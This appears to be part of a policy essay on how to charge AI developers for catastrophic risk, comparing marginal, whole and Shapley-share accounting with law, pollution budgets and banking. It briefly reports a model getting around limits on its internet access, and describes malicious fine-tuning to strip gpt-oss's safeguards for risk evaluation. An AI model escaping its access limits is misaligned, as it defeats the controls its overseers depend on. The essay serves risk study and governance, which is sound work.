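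European rules may allow part of this approach. Williams and colleagues read the code of practice for the EU's AI Act as allowing companies to compare themselves with open models when they set security measures. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for measures against misuse or accidents.

### The gpt-oss release

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, it argued partly from how much risk the release would add. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the company can't withdraw the copy. So OpenAI had to consider what the models could do for a capable wrongdoer who had removed their safeguards.

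In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as they could, a method they call "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, they gave it web browsing and rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a coding environment to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a hacker breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

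The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold in both areas. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI reported in the model's documentation that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained gpt-oss without any malicious training. The comparison may therefore have overstated the capability gpt-oss added, since retraining the other models in the same way might have closed the remaining gap. The researchers wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

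OpenAI did not use section 4.3 to release gpt-oss. The section covers models with High or Critical capability, and OpenAI's tests had put gpt-oss below High even after malicious training, so there were no High safeguards to lower. That result already supported release, and the comparison with rival models was additional support. If the maliciously trained version had reached High, OpenAI could have released gpt-oss only by arguing that other open models had made the danger unavoidable, which would have been a much harder test of the added-risk position.

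The evidence also consists of test scores rather than probabilities of catastrophe. A near-tie on biology tests suggests that two models are close substitutes, but we can't infer the size of the marginal risk from it, let alone the total. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, the next company to make this comparison could count it as an existing model.

### Whether any company has used its clause

No company appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause. Williams and colleagues name no case up to October 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have made the public acknowledgement that its clause requires. The lack of an announcement is stronger evidence that OpenAI has not invoked its clause than that the other companies have not invoked theirs. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not attach a similar promise to the provisions described above, so a comparison with rivals could influence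 their decisions without outsiders learning of it.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that cites the Financial Times, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is not evidence that Anthropic used a rival's conduct to justify lowering its safeguards. The article did not identify the part, and companies also activate parts of these policies when they add safeguards, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

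The clauses may also be hard to use honestly. A company would have to establish what its rival's model can do and how good the rival's safeguards are, often from public statements that are incomplete or flattering. Williams and colleagues point out that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold. A company that cannot settle the question for a model it built and can test freely will find it harder to "rigorously confirm" the answer for someone else's.

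A rule that charges only added risk could have recommended the best-known unilateral step of 2026, OpenAI's pause in September. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them got around the limits on its internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the company's November post. Other developers' systems, whether safer or more dangerous, would not make the escape of a company's own system redundant, so most of the risk of that escape is risk the company adds.

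The pause did create a competitive disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that in late November OpenAI cited this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals.

### One company's decision and a rule for all of them

The strongest objection is to the argument's scope, not its logic. Counting only added risk is sound advice for one company making one decision while its rivals' conduct is held fixed. It does not follow that every company should adopt this as a rule, because then no company's conduct can be treated as fixed.

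Suppose two developers have equally capable models. The chance of catastrophic misuse is 0.2% if both have good safeguards and 2% if either lacks them, since a wrongdoer will use whichever model is unprotected. If the rival has no safeguards, a developer's own safeguards would change nothing, so on the substitution argument it doesn't need them. If the rival does have them, dropping its own would raise the risk by 1.8 percentage points, so it should keep them. Both answers are correct, but a developer that follows them will do whatever its rival is already doing. Two unprotected developers who reason this way will stay at 2%, although together they could get down to 0.2%.

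Unlike either company, a regulator sets a rule for both at once, so it can take into account that the risk falls by nine-tenths if both install safeguards. If it charged each developer only for marginal risk, each unprotected developer would be charged nothing and have no reason to change.

The race argument has a similar limit. It depends on a company being more careful than the rivals that would take its place. Every company has reason to think this of itself, but they cannot all be right. In the original version of the three-developer race, where all three were equally careless, each could tell itself that stopping alone would hardly lower the risk.

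Defenders can reply that a company does not set the rules. Anthropic can't choose what OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory does, and it would be strange to ask it to act as though it could. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a company has no influence over its rivals. In the example of the two unprotected developers, suppose there is a 10% chance that if one installs safeguards, the other will follow, perhaps because customers or legislators begin to expect it. Installing them then lowers the expected risk by 0.18 points, a tenth of the reduction the two could achieve together. Whether that is worth the cost depends on how much one company's example influences others, which nobody has measured.

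Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3 at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post on the forum LessWrong when it came out. He had been an early advocate of policies like Anthropic's and had hoped they would force companies to improve their safeguards in time. He wrote that the policy had pushed Anthropic to make its models more resistant to attempts to bypass their restrictions, but had worked less well for information security. He also noted that earlier versions had always let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. People had come to read the policy as a promise to stop development even if other companies continued, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

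On this view, version 3 made explicit what the competitor clause had already implied. Karnofsky preferred to change the policy openly in advance rather than leave a promise in place until the company had to invoke its exception. He considered a voluntary pause across the industry unlikely, so he thought Anthropic would lose little by no longer implying that it would stop first.

His case is strongest on honesty, because a company that expects to use an exception misleads people by advertising the rule. It is weaker on how the change affects others, because a promise that a company might break can still put pressure on its rivals while it is in force. Critics have treated the change as a loss. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough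 assurance about risk. Calvin also lists a remark that he attributes to the company, "you can't do safety from second place", which summarises the race argument.

Karnofsky was defending one company's choice about what to promise. Even if most of what he wrote is right, it doesn't settle how a regulator should charge several companies against a shared budget.

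## The case for charging a developer's whole risk

On the whole-risk view, a developer's charge isn't reduced because its rivals offer similar models. If its model carries a 2% chance of helping a terrorist build a biological weapon, the full 2% counts against the shared budget, even if four other companies sell models that would have helped the terrorist equally well. Supporters appeal to morality, to the rules of other dangerous trades, to the law on harm with several causes, and to the practical point that a cap works only if someone adds up how much of it each developer uses. Some of these arguments support charging for standalone risk, and others support charging for attributed risk.

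### Two gunmen and one victim

The moral argument goes back to "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In Parfit's example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If only one of them had held his fire, the man would still have died.

Parfit agrees that, in the sense that matters morally, neither gunman harmed the man. Under his principle C6, an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had acted otherwise, which is close to a marginal charge. But he rejects the conclusion that neither gunman acted wrongly. Under his principle C7, an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm.

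This needs a rule for who belongs to the set. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did nothing wrong. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

The rule gives sensible answers for the five perfect substitutes. The terrorist needs only one model, so the smallest group that could have stopped him is all five developers. A sixth company whose model refuses every such request is, like Astaire, outside that group. Under C7, the five developers therefore act wrongly, even though a marginal charge lets each of them off. The rule has trouble when a weapon needs help from any two of the five models. Any four developers could then prevent the harm by withdrawing, so there are five smallest groups. Parfit runs into the same problem with five people on a platform where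 the weight of four would raise a lift and save a hundred miners, and he concedes that his rule needs a further claim.

C7 also doesn't determine how much to charge. Under C7, each gunman may have acted wrongly, but that leaves open whether to count one death or half a death against each. Parfit rejects the idea that each person produces a share of the total. Suppose four rescuers are enough to save the hundred miners, and a fifth could save ten other people by going elsewhere. Counting by shares, he seems to do better by joining the four, since his share would be twenty lives rather than ten. But the miners would have survived without him, and if he joins the four, the ten others die.

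The most serious reply to Parfit's argument came from Parfit himself. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew the appeal to sets of acts and wrote that the mistake had been his. He now distinguished what a person ought to do given all the facts (the objective sense) from what he ought to do given what he has reason to believe (the subjective sense). Objectively, the gunmen acted wrongly together, but neither did so individually. Each may still deserve blame, because each tried to kill and had reason to think his shot would do it.

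This helps AI developers who rely on the added-risk position. A company that releases a model with good reason to believe that rivals have made it redundant is not trying to kill anyone, and if it is right, the release adds no deaths. In his notes for a missing part of the draft, Parfit writes that when average and marginal effects differ, "we should appeal to the marginal effects".

Parfit still leaves the company one duty, which is to hold back if doing so requires no sacrifice and there is any chance that enough others will hold back too. But safeguards usually require some sacrifice, and Parfit notes that even a small one changes the problem, because a person who holds back alone then makes things slightly worse.

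Ben Eggleston (2009), in *Does Participation Matter?*, also finds an inconsistency in Parfit's treatment of people whose participation is redundant. There is certainly a tension in the 1984 chapter, where Parfit condemns a gunman whose bullet was redundant but would send the fifth rescuer away because his weight isn't needed.

The only part of the argument that still holds is the claim that the gunmen together acted wrongly. A regulator can address all the developers at once, so it can use that claim to justify a cap on their total risk, but the claim does not justify charging each developer for the whole risk.

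### Laboratories, airlines and pharmacies

One critic in an online argument about marginal risk compares AI companies with laboratories that do gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The critic imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it runs a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The laboratory then learns that another is just as careless, and the critic thinks it obvious that this does not make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation. They find it hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

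Both judgments seem right, but a rule that charges only added risk would lead to the same judgments. If the laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance of a pandemic is 1.99% a month with both and 1% with one, so each adds 0.99 percentage points. Over a year, one careless laboratory carries a risk of 11.4%, and a second adds another 10.1 points. The same goes for airlines, since a crash by one company does not reduce the harm from a crash by another. The examples show that "everyone else is doing it" is a bad excuse, but they don't help choose between the charging rules.

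Some AI risks work the same way. Williams and colleagues expect harms such as bad health advice and damage to users' mental health to grow with the number of people who use a risky model. A second careless company would therefore harm additional people.

Pharmacy is a harder test because customers can switch sellers. A pharmacist who sells opioids without a prescription cannot defend himself by showing that the shop next door would have sold them. The rule holds him to the full standard even though his marginal risk may be close to zero, which makes it a better precedent for charging a developer's whole risk. But the authority that licenses pharmacies can close both shops, so it has no reason to treat either one's conduct as fixed. An AI company's main rival may answer to another government, beyond the reach of the company's own regulator. The precedent therefore supports whole-risk charging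 by a regulator with power over all the substitutes more than it supports the same rule for a company acting alone.

Some other dangerous industries also use comparisons to set safety requirements. Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation named from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. GAMAB uses the comparison to set a minimum level of safety, whereas an AI company's competitor clause uses it to permit less protection than the company would otherwise require.

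### What courts do when the but-for test fails

The law of negligence starts from a rule much like the marginal charge. As Lord Phillips explains in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), claimants must show on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that they would not have suffered the damage but for the defendant's wrongful conduct.

Under a strict counterfactual test, neither of Parfit's gunmen would be held responsible. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré, whom Parfit quotes in his 1988 draft, wrote that in such cases the test "must break down altogether" unless the law also accepts causes that were sufficient but not necessary.

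Williams and colleagues apply the point to the worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to make him ill. No single mine's precautions would have saved him, but in some jurisdictions, they write, courts would hold every mine liable. Attributed risk gives a similar answer if we count the illness as coming through all five mines, although the marginal and standalone charges are both zero. Williams and colleagues also suggest that an AI company may weaken its legal position if it installs safeguards and later removes them because of a competitor, since the safeguards show that it foresaw the danger. They don't claim to offer a full legal analysis.

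The best-known asbestos cases involve a different problem, in which nobody can tell whose conduct did the damage. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), two widows and a dying man sued over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. More than one employer or site operator had exposed each of the men to the dust. Scientists could not show which exposure started the disease, so no claimant could satisfy the but-for test against any defendant, and the Court of Appeal ruled against all three. The House of Lords reversed the decision, holding that it was enough that a defendant had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this might make an employer pay for a disease it had not caused, but thought it a greater injustice to leave the victims with nothing.

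The courts then had to decide how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus* (2006) the House of Lords limited each one to its share of the risk, which it expected courts to measure mainly by the length and intensity of exposure. Later that year, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma and made every responsible employer liable for all of the damage. In *Sienkiewicz*, Enid Costello's work at a factory had raised her risk of the disease by 18%, from 24 to 28.39 cases per million. The rest of her risk came from asbestos in the general environment, but her employer was still liable in full. Lord Phillips called the consequences of the law "draconian" and added that Parliament had willed them.

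These liability rules don't carry over well to a risk budget, though they look like strong support for charging every developer in full. Liability for the whole is joint, so the victim collects the damages only once, however many employers owe them, and an employer that pays can usually seek contributions from the others. A risk budget has no such correction, so full charges add up. The courts also apply these rules after the harm has happened, and only to defendants who breached a duty. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have some standalone risk, and would be charged for it under the whole-risk position.

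Some of the courts' dissatisfaction also concerns a problem that the marginal charge avoids. In an earlier dermatitis case that Lord Phillips discusses, Lord Salmon imagined an employer who raised a worker's risk from 52% to 90%. That employer would escape liability because the worker would probably have fallen ill anyway, while an employer who raised the risk from 48% to 60% would be liable. Lord Salmon thought this made no sense. A marginal charge would be 38 points for the first employer and 12 for the second, so the employer who added more risk would be charged more.

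The Supreme Court of California took a different approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Between 1941 and 1971 drug companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, and some daughters of women who took it developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Judith Sindell could not find out which company's product her mother had taken.

The court already had a rule for unknown culprits. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired carelessly towards the plaintiff and a shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could clear himself. It declined to apply this rule unchanged to DES, because only five of the manufacturers were parties to Sindell's appeal and the real culprit might not be among them. Instead, it extended the rule so that each producer pays in proportion to its share of the market, according to *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories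 (1980)*, a summary held by Arizona State University.

The California rule uses each company's market share to estimate the chance that the harm came through its product, which is the company's attributed risk. The rule does not charge any company for the whole harm, and the charge does not depend on what would have happened without that company.

### A pollution budget for a river

The United States runs a kind of shared budget for polluted water. When a river fails its quality standards, the Clean Water Act requires regulators to calculate its total maximum daily load, the largest amount of a pollutant that the river can receive and still meet the standards. That total has to cover allocations for each factory and sewage works that discharges through a pipe and for diffuse sources such as farm runoff, plus a margin of safety for what the regulators don't know.

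Suppose the fish in a river die if it receives more than 80 kilograms of phosphorus a day. Three plants each discharge 50 kilograms and farms add 10, for a total of 160. If any one plant closed, the river would still receive 110 kilograms and the fish would still die, so each plant's marginal effect on the fish is zero. The water authority doesn't need to consider that effect to set limits. It reserves 10 of the 80 kilograms for the farms and 10 as a margin of safety, which leaves 60 for the plants. If it divides this equally, each plant must cut its discharge from 50 kilograms to 20.

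The authority's response to other polluters is also the opposite of the AI companies' competitor clauses. If the farm runoff doubled and the authority could not stop it, the plants would have 50 kilograms to share instead of 60. An AI regulator using the same method would subtract the risk from developers outside its reach before dividing the rest of the budget. This can become unreasonable when the models are perfect substitutes, because one foreign developer could then use up the whole budget and the regulator would have to forbid domestic models that add no risk.

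The practical case for adding up risks is strongest when each risk is small. Parfit describes engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. A nuclear reactor may have many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. If the world runs that risk a million times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. An engineer who looks at a single component would miss this, and so would an AI company that asks only whether its own change makes a meaningful difference.

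The comparison's weak point is that probabilities, unlike kilograms of phosphorus, often can't be added together. Phosphorus from one plant is physically distinct from phosphorus from another. But if a terrorist has a 2% chance of getting help from one model and a 2% chance of getting it from another, the chance that he gets help from at least one may still be 2%. Attributed risk is the closest thing AI has to a kilogram of phosphorus, since it counts the risk that actually comes from each developer's models.

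Standalone risk is easier to administer, though, because a developer can estimate it by studying its own model. Attributed risk depends on which models people would otherwise use and how well rivals protect theirs, and much of that information is confidential.

### What attributed risk repairs

The most obvious objection to standalone charges is that they count the same risk several times. Five perfect substitutes, charged 2% each, would use 10% of the budget for a 2% risk. Attributed charges of 0.4% each avoid this, as long as the regulator splits the charge for any catastrophe that involves several systems.

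Standalone charges can also keep out a safer newcomer. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic accident rises in proportion to how much people use a system. One developer serves the whole market, and its 2% risk fills a 2% budget. A newcomer offers a system that would carry a 0.5% risk if it served everyone. Standalone charges would sum to 2.5%, so the regulator would have to refuse the newcomer. Yet if the newcomer took half the market, the older developer's attributed risk would fall to 1%, the newcomer's would be 0.25%, and the total would be about 1.25%. Under attributed charges, the regulator could admit the newcomer if it recalculated the older developer's charge when the newcomer entered.

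Both readings of whole risk are open to the complaint that they charge developers for harm they can't prevent. If one of the five substitutes installed a perfect filter, its attributed risk would fall from 0.4% to zero. But the terrorist would go to one of the other four, each of their charges would rise to 0.5%, and the total danger would still be 2%. A defender of the whole-risk position can answer that the charge covers only the use of the developer's own system, which it can stop, and that the danger would disappear if all five did the same. This is a fair answer about blame, but it is less reassuring to a company that pays for the filter while the other four do nothing.

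Attributed risk has its own problem, because it changes with market share. Suppose one of the five models becomes so popular that the terrorist has a 60% chance of choosing it. Its developer's charge rises from 0.4% to 1.2%, and the other four fall to 0.2% each, although nobody has changed a model or a safeguard. If the four smaller developers closed, the remaining one would be charged the full 2%. In the example with the newcomer, the safer company could cut its charge to zero by leaving the market, but the total risk would then go back up to 2%.

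Attributed risk therefore lowers a developer's charge when it has rivals, even if their models are just as dangerous. Only standalone risk makes the charge independent of what rivals do, but the standalone charges can add up to several times the actual risk.

Market share may also be a poor measure of where the harm will come from. It worked tolerably for DES because the companies used one formula and, according to Sindell's complaint, pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had in stock. A terrorist may instead seek out the model with the weakest safeguards, in which case a small, careless company could account for most of the attributed risk. Or, as Williams and colleagues suggest, he may not know which model is riskiest and settle for a well-known one. A regulator would need to know each developer's share of dangerous use, which could differ greatly from its share of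 customers.

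## The case for dividing the total among developers

The shared-total position is to divide the total risk, R(N), fully among the developers. A regulator can then add up the charges to check whether the total risk fits the budget, which is not possible with marginal or standalone charges.

A total can be divided in infinitely many ways. An equal split allocates the full total, but it would charge a developer whose model refuses every dangerous request as much as one whose model helps. The Shapley share is the best-known proposal for a fair division.

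### Shapley's formula

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953, in "A Value for n-Person Games", as a way to judge in advance what a player can expect from a game with several players. According to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it has since become a central concept in cooperative game theory. For risk, the formula is:

Shapley share of i = sum, over every group S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ R(S with i) − R(S) ]

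Here n is the number of developers and |S| is the number in group S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before developer i. The second is the risk that i adds to the group. The formula therefore averages the risk a developer adds across all orders of arrival.

Shapley showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

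- Full allocation: the shares sum to R(N).
- Symmetry: two developers that add the same risk to every group of the others pay the same.
- Null player: a developer that adds no risk to any group pays nothing.
- Linearity: if the total is the sum of two separate dangers, a developer's charge is the sum of its charges for each.

The shares always sum to R(N) because the risks that developers add in any one order sum to R(N), and averaging over all the orders doesn't change that sum.

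Together with full allocation, the other three conditions allow only one formula. Any pattern of risk can be built by adding and subtracting simple dangers, each of which arises only when a particular group of developers is complete. If a simple danger needs k developers, the null-player condition means that everyone else is charged nothing, symmetry makes the k charges equal, and full allocation makes each charge 1/k of the danger. By linearity, a developer's total charge is the sum of its charges for the added dangers minus its charges for the subtracted ones.

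### Three developers in six orders

Suppose developers A and B are perfect substitutes for a 2% misuse risk, and C has an independent 1% accident risk. The total is 3%, if we ignore the 0.02 points by which the two dangers overlap. Three developers can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| A, C, B | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 2% | 1% |
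| B, C, A | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| C, A, B | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Average | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Each developer is charged 1%, and the charges sum to the full 3% risk. The marginal charges would be 0%, 0% and 1%, which account for only a third of the risk. The standalone charges would be 2%, 2% and 1%, which sum to 5%.

A simpler fix would be to scale the standalone charges down until they add up to the total. *On a capital allocation principle coherent with the Solvency 2 standard formula* (2018), a paper on insurance rules, lists a "haircut" method of this kind among those in common use. Here it would charge A and B 1.2% each and C 0.6%. C would then be charged for only part of a risk that it alone creates, because A and B overlap. Linearity rules this out because it requires the regulator to allocate the misuse risk and the accident risk separately.

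Linearity also helps when the regulator is unsure of the facts. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that A and B are perfect substitutes, which would make each one's charge 1%, and a 40% chance that their risks add, which would make it 2%. A and B then each have a charge of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.4%. C's charge is still 1%, so the charges sum to 3.8%, which is the expected total.

### How economists divided the risk of a banking crisis

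The nearest precedent comes from banking. After the 2008 crisis, regulators wanted to know how much each bank contributed to the risk that the whole system would fail. In *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (2009), Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, proposed measuring each bank's contribution by its Shapley share.

In this model of bank failures, the total risk is the average loss across the worst 0.2% of outcomes, a measure called expected shortfall. A bank fails when its assets fall below a threshold, and those assets depend partly on a factor common to all banks and partly on the bank's own luck. The model gives a loss distribution for any group of banks, from which one can calculate how much risk each bank adds to every group.

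They applied the method to 20 large international institutions, using data from the end of 2007. No single characteristic was a good guide to a bank's share. The institution with the fourth-largest share was one of the smallest and least exposed to the common factor, but it was relatively likely to fail. A bank's share also rose more than proportionally with its size. In a hypothetical system of ten banks that differed only in size, the largest was about five times as big as the smallest, but its share was nearly ten times as large. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) later proved this result more generally in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*.

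A regulator could use each bank's share of systemic risk to set its capital requirement, the funds it must hold to absorb losses. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) compares two rules that bring the system to the same level of risk. One makes every bank equally safe on its own, and the other equalises the banks' systemic importance, adjusted for size. When banks differed only in their exposure to a risk factor they all shared, the second rule required less capital overall.

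The same paper also shows that allocating all of the risk does not determine each bank's share. One procedure measures a bank's contribution, which is what it adds to the risk of each group of banks, and another measures its participation, which is its expected loss in a system-wide crisis. In one example with five small and five large banks, the benchmark crisis was the failure of two large banks. The contribution procedure assigned 34% of the risk to the small banks, while the participation procedure assigned them none, even though the system's risk would have halved without them. With a higher correlation between failures, the benchmark crisis became the failure of four small banks, and the participation procedure assigned all of the risk to the small banks.

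Participation is close to attributed risk because it is based on whose losses make up the disaster. The researchers recommend participation for pricing insurance against a crisis and contribution for rules meant to limit the risk. Their reasoning favours the Shapley share over attributed risk for a shared AI budget, although their model leaves out loans between banks, through which one failure can cause another.

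### Euler allocation

Banks also divide risk internally, among business units and trading desks, and here they often use Euler allocation, named after a theorem of Leonhard Euler. It requires a measure of risk that doubles when every position doubles. As *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) explains, the units' charges then add up to the risk of the whole portfolio. Each unit's charge is its size multiplied by the rate at which total risk rises as the unit grows slightly:

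charge of unit i = xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ

Suppose a bank has two desks with independent results and measures risk by standard deviation, which describes how widely results vary. One desk has a risk of $3 million and the other $4 million. Together they have a risk of $5 million, the square root of 3² + 4². Removing the first desk would lower the total by $1 million, and removing the second would lower it by $2 million, so the marginal charges sum to only $3 million. Euler allocation charges the desks $1.8 million and $3.2 million, and Shapley shares are $2 million and $3 million, so both methods divide the full $5 million.

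Bankers have a practical reason to prefer Euler allocation. *Capital allocation and risk appetite under Solvency II framework* (2015) reports a result by Dirk Tasche that no other allocation is compatible with measuring each unit's return on the capital charged to it. Under Euler allocation, if a unit earns a better return on its charge than the bank earns overall, expanding that unit slightly will raise the bank's return. However, *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) notes that charges can be negative when one part of a portfolio offsets losses in another.

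The method transfers poorly to AI catastrophes. *Euler Allocation*, an unsigned online guide, proposes to pass risk budgets down through an AI organisation as banks pass them from the board to the trading desk. It acknowledges that AI has no suitable risk measure yet, since company safety levels are tiers and not a smooth scale. A probability also can't keep doubling with activity, because it can't exceed 100%. For the five independent developers with a 2% accident risk each, if accident rates rise in proportion to activity, Euler charges would sum to 9.13%, slightly less than the total risk of 9.61%. With the five perfect substitutes, expanding any one model slightly adds no danger, so every Euler charge is zero and the method fails in the same way as the marginal charge.

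### Credit for good deeds

In *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere argued that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, should stop measuring their impact by what would have happened without them and use Shapley values instead. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

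In one of his examples, ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it, and the first release does all the damage. The damage would have been the same if any one person had not released their copy, so under counterfactual reasoning no one is responsible for any of it. Under the Shapley value, each person is responsible for a tenth of the damage.

Sempere also objects that counterfactual credit rewards strategic timing. If two donors must each give $1,000 to complete a project, one can wait until the other has paid and then claim credit for the whole result. Charging AI developers once, on release, also rewards waiting, because the first of several substitutes is charged for all the risk and later ones for none. Shapley shares don't depend on the actual order of release, so a developer gains nothing by arriving late.

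Sempere's strongest claim is that people who each maximise Shapley value per dollar will maximise the total good per dollar. He generalises, with an informal proof, from cases like the following. Suppose twenty people can either join one project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. If the other nineteen have joined, each person's counterfactual impact in the joint project is 100, so all twenty may join and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley credit for the joint project would be only 5, so people who maximise Shapley credit will work separately and produce 200.

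### What a regulator would have to know

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used Shapley values to divide catastrophic risk among AI developers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) comes closest. It uses them to divide the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks among the factors in each risk model, and finds that none of the four main factors clearly drives the total. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* divides risk among the actions of AI agents.

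A regulator who wanted to divide the total among companies would need R(S) for every possible group. Twelve developers form 4,095 groups, not counting the empty one. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) notes that exact Shapley values are very hard to compute in general but that sampling methods work well, and a computer can handle twelve players exactly. The main difficulty is evidence. Only one of these groups exists at a time, so nobody can observe, for example, the risk in a world with only Meta and xAI.

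Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, reach a similar verdict about charity. They find that the Shapley value would in principle correctly measure each contribution to projects whose benefits arrive all at once, after enough people have contributed. But calculating it, they conclude, requires far more information than anyone has about aid and development.

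If all the dangers are independent, the regulator needs only one probability per developer. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives the example of three computers with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of being hacked. The chance that at least one is hacked is 72%, which is divided into shares of 38, 23 and 11 percentage points. In the example with A, B and C, the regulator needed only two risk figures and the fact that A and B are substitutes. But that fact determined the result, and it is much harder to establish than a bank's chance of default, which Tarashev and colleagues could estimate from share prices.

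### Who counts as a developer

Shapley shares also depend on how the regulator draws up its list of developers. Suppose A splits into two laboratories, each with the same model as before. Any one of the three developers could now create the 2% risk alone, so each is charged 0.67%. B's charge falls from 1% to 0.67%, although B has changed nothing and the total risk is still 2%. A's two laboratories are together charged 1.33% instead of 1%.

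Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, considers it a flaw that people can gain credit by splitting up. For a charge, the incentive is reversed, so developers of substitutes can lower their total charge by merging. Developers of complements, however, can lower theirs by splitting. In the earlier example, two models are dangerous only together, one that plans cyberattacks and one that writes the code, and each is charged 0.5%. If the planner's developer opens a second laboratory with the same model, its two laboratories are charged 0.17% each, so duplicating a dangerous model lowers the developer's total charge to 0.33%. The coder's charge rises to 0.67%.

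Sempere would also like the rule to reward effort and to give the same result however people group themselves. But the four conditions already determine the formula, which has neither property, so no rule can meet all of these requirements. He suggests an official list of agents as one way around the grouping problem. A regulator could treat all laboratories under common ownership as one developer, though this would not help when former employees start a company with a similar model.

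The total could also be divided among people who are not developers. If the terrorist who needs A's or B's model counts as a player, he is charged two-thirds of the 2% risk, because the danger requires him but either model will do. A and B are then charged 0.33% each. That may be right as a judgment of blame, but it charges most of the risk to someone who will ignore the budget. The same question applies to chip makers and cloud providers further up the supply chain.

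Even with an agreed list, each developer's share shrinks as others enter with equivalent models. Ten such developers would each be charged 0.2% for the 2% risk, and a hundred would each be charged 0.02%. This does no harm if the regulator adds up the charges, but it would mislead a regulator who compared each charge with a fixed limit per company, because enough new entrants would bring every charge under the limit.

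### A fair share and a decision

Shapley shares are least useful to a developer deciding what to do. A and C are each charged 1%. Shutting down C would lower the total by one percentage point, but shutting down A would leave it unchanged and double B's charge to 2%. A regulator with money to improve one developer's safeguards couldn't tell from the equal charges where to spend it.

Critics of Sempere's essay made the same point about donations. Suppose an intervention saves three lives for $5,000, and another donor is 99.9% certain to pay for it. A second intervention would save one life and has no other donor. Splitting the credit for the first gives each donor 1.5 lives, so someone who maximises Shapley value will fund it and almost certainly achieve nothing. Parfit's fifth rescuer makes the same mistake if he counts his share of the miners when he could do more good elsewhere.

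Defenders replied that this misapplies the method. If the other donor's decision is already settled, they argued, it should be treated as background and the donor should not be counted as a player. The Shapley value then equals the counterfactual value. One critic had proposed the same hybrid, in which only people whose decisions are still open share the credit. Others answered that few decisions are settled, because large donors meet repeatedly and adjust to one another's behaviour. A later essay, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, defends the Shapley value for situations in which people cooperate, and notes that most of the world broadly shares effective altruism's goals, if not its priorities.

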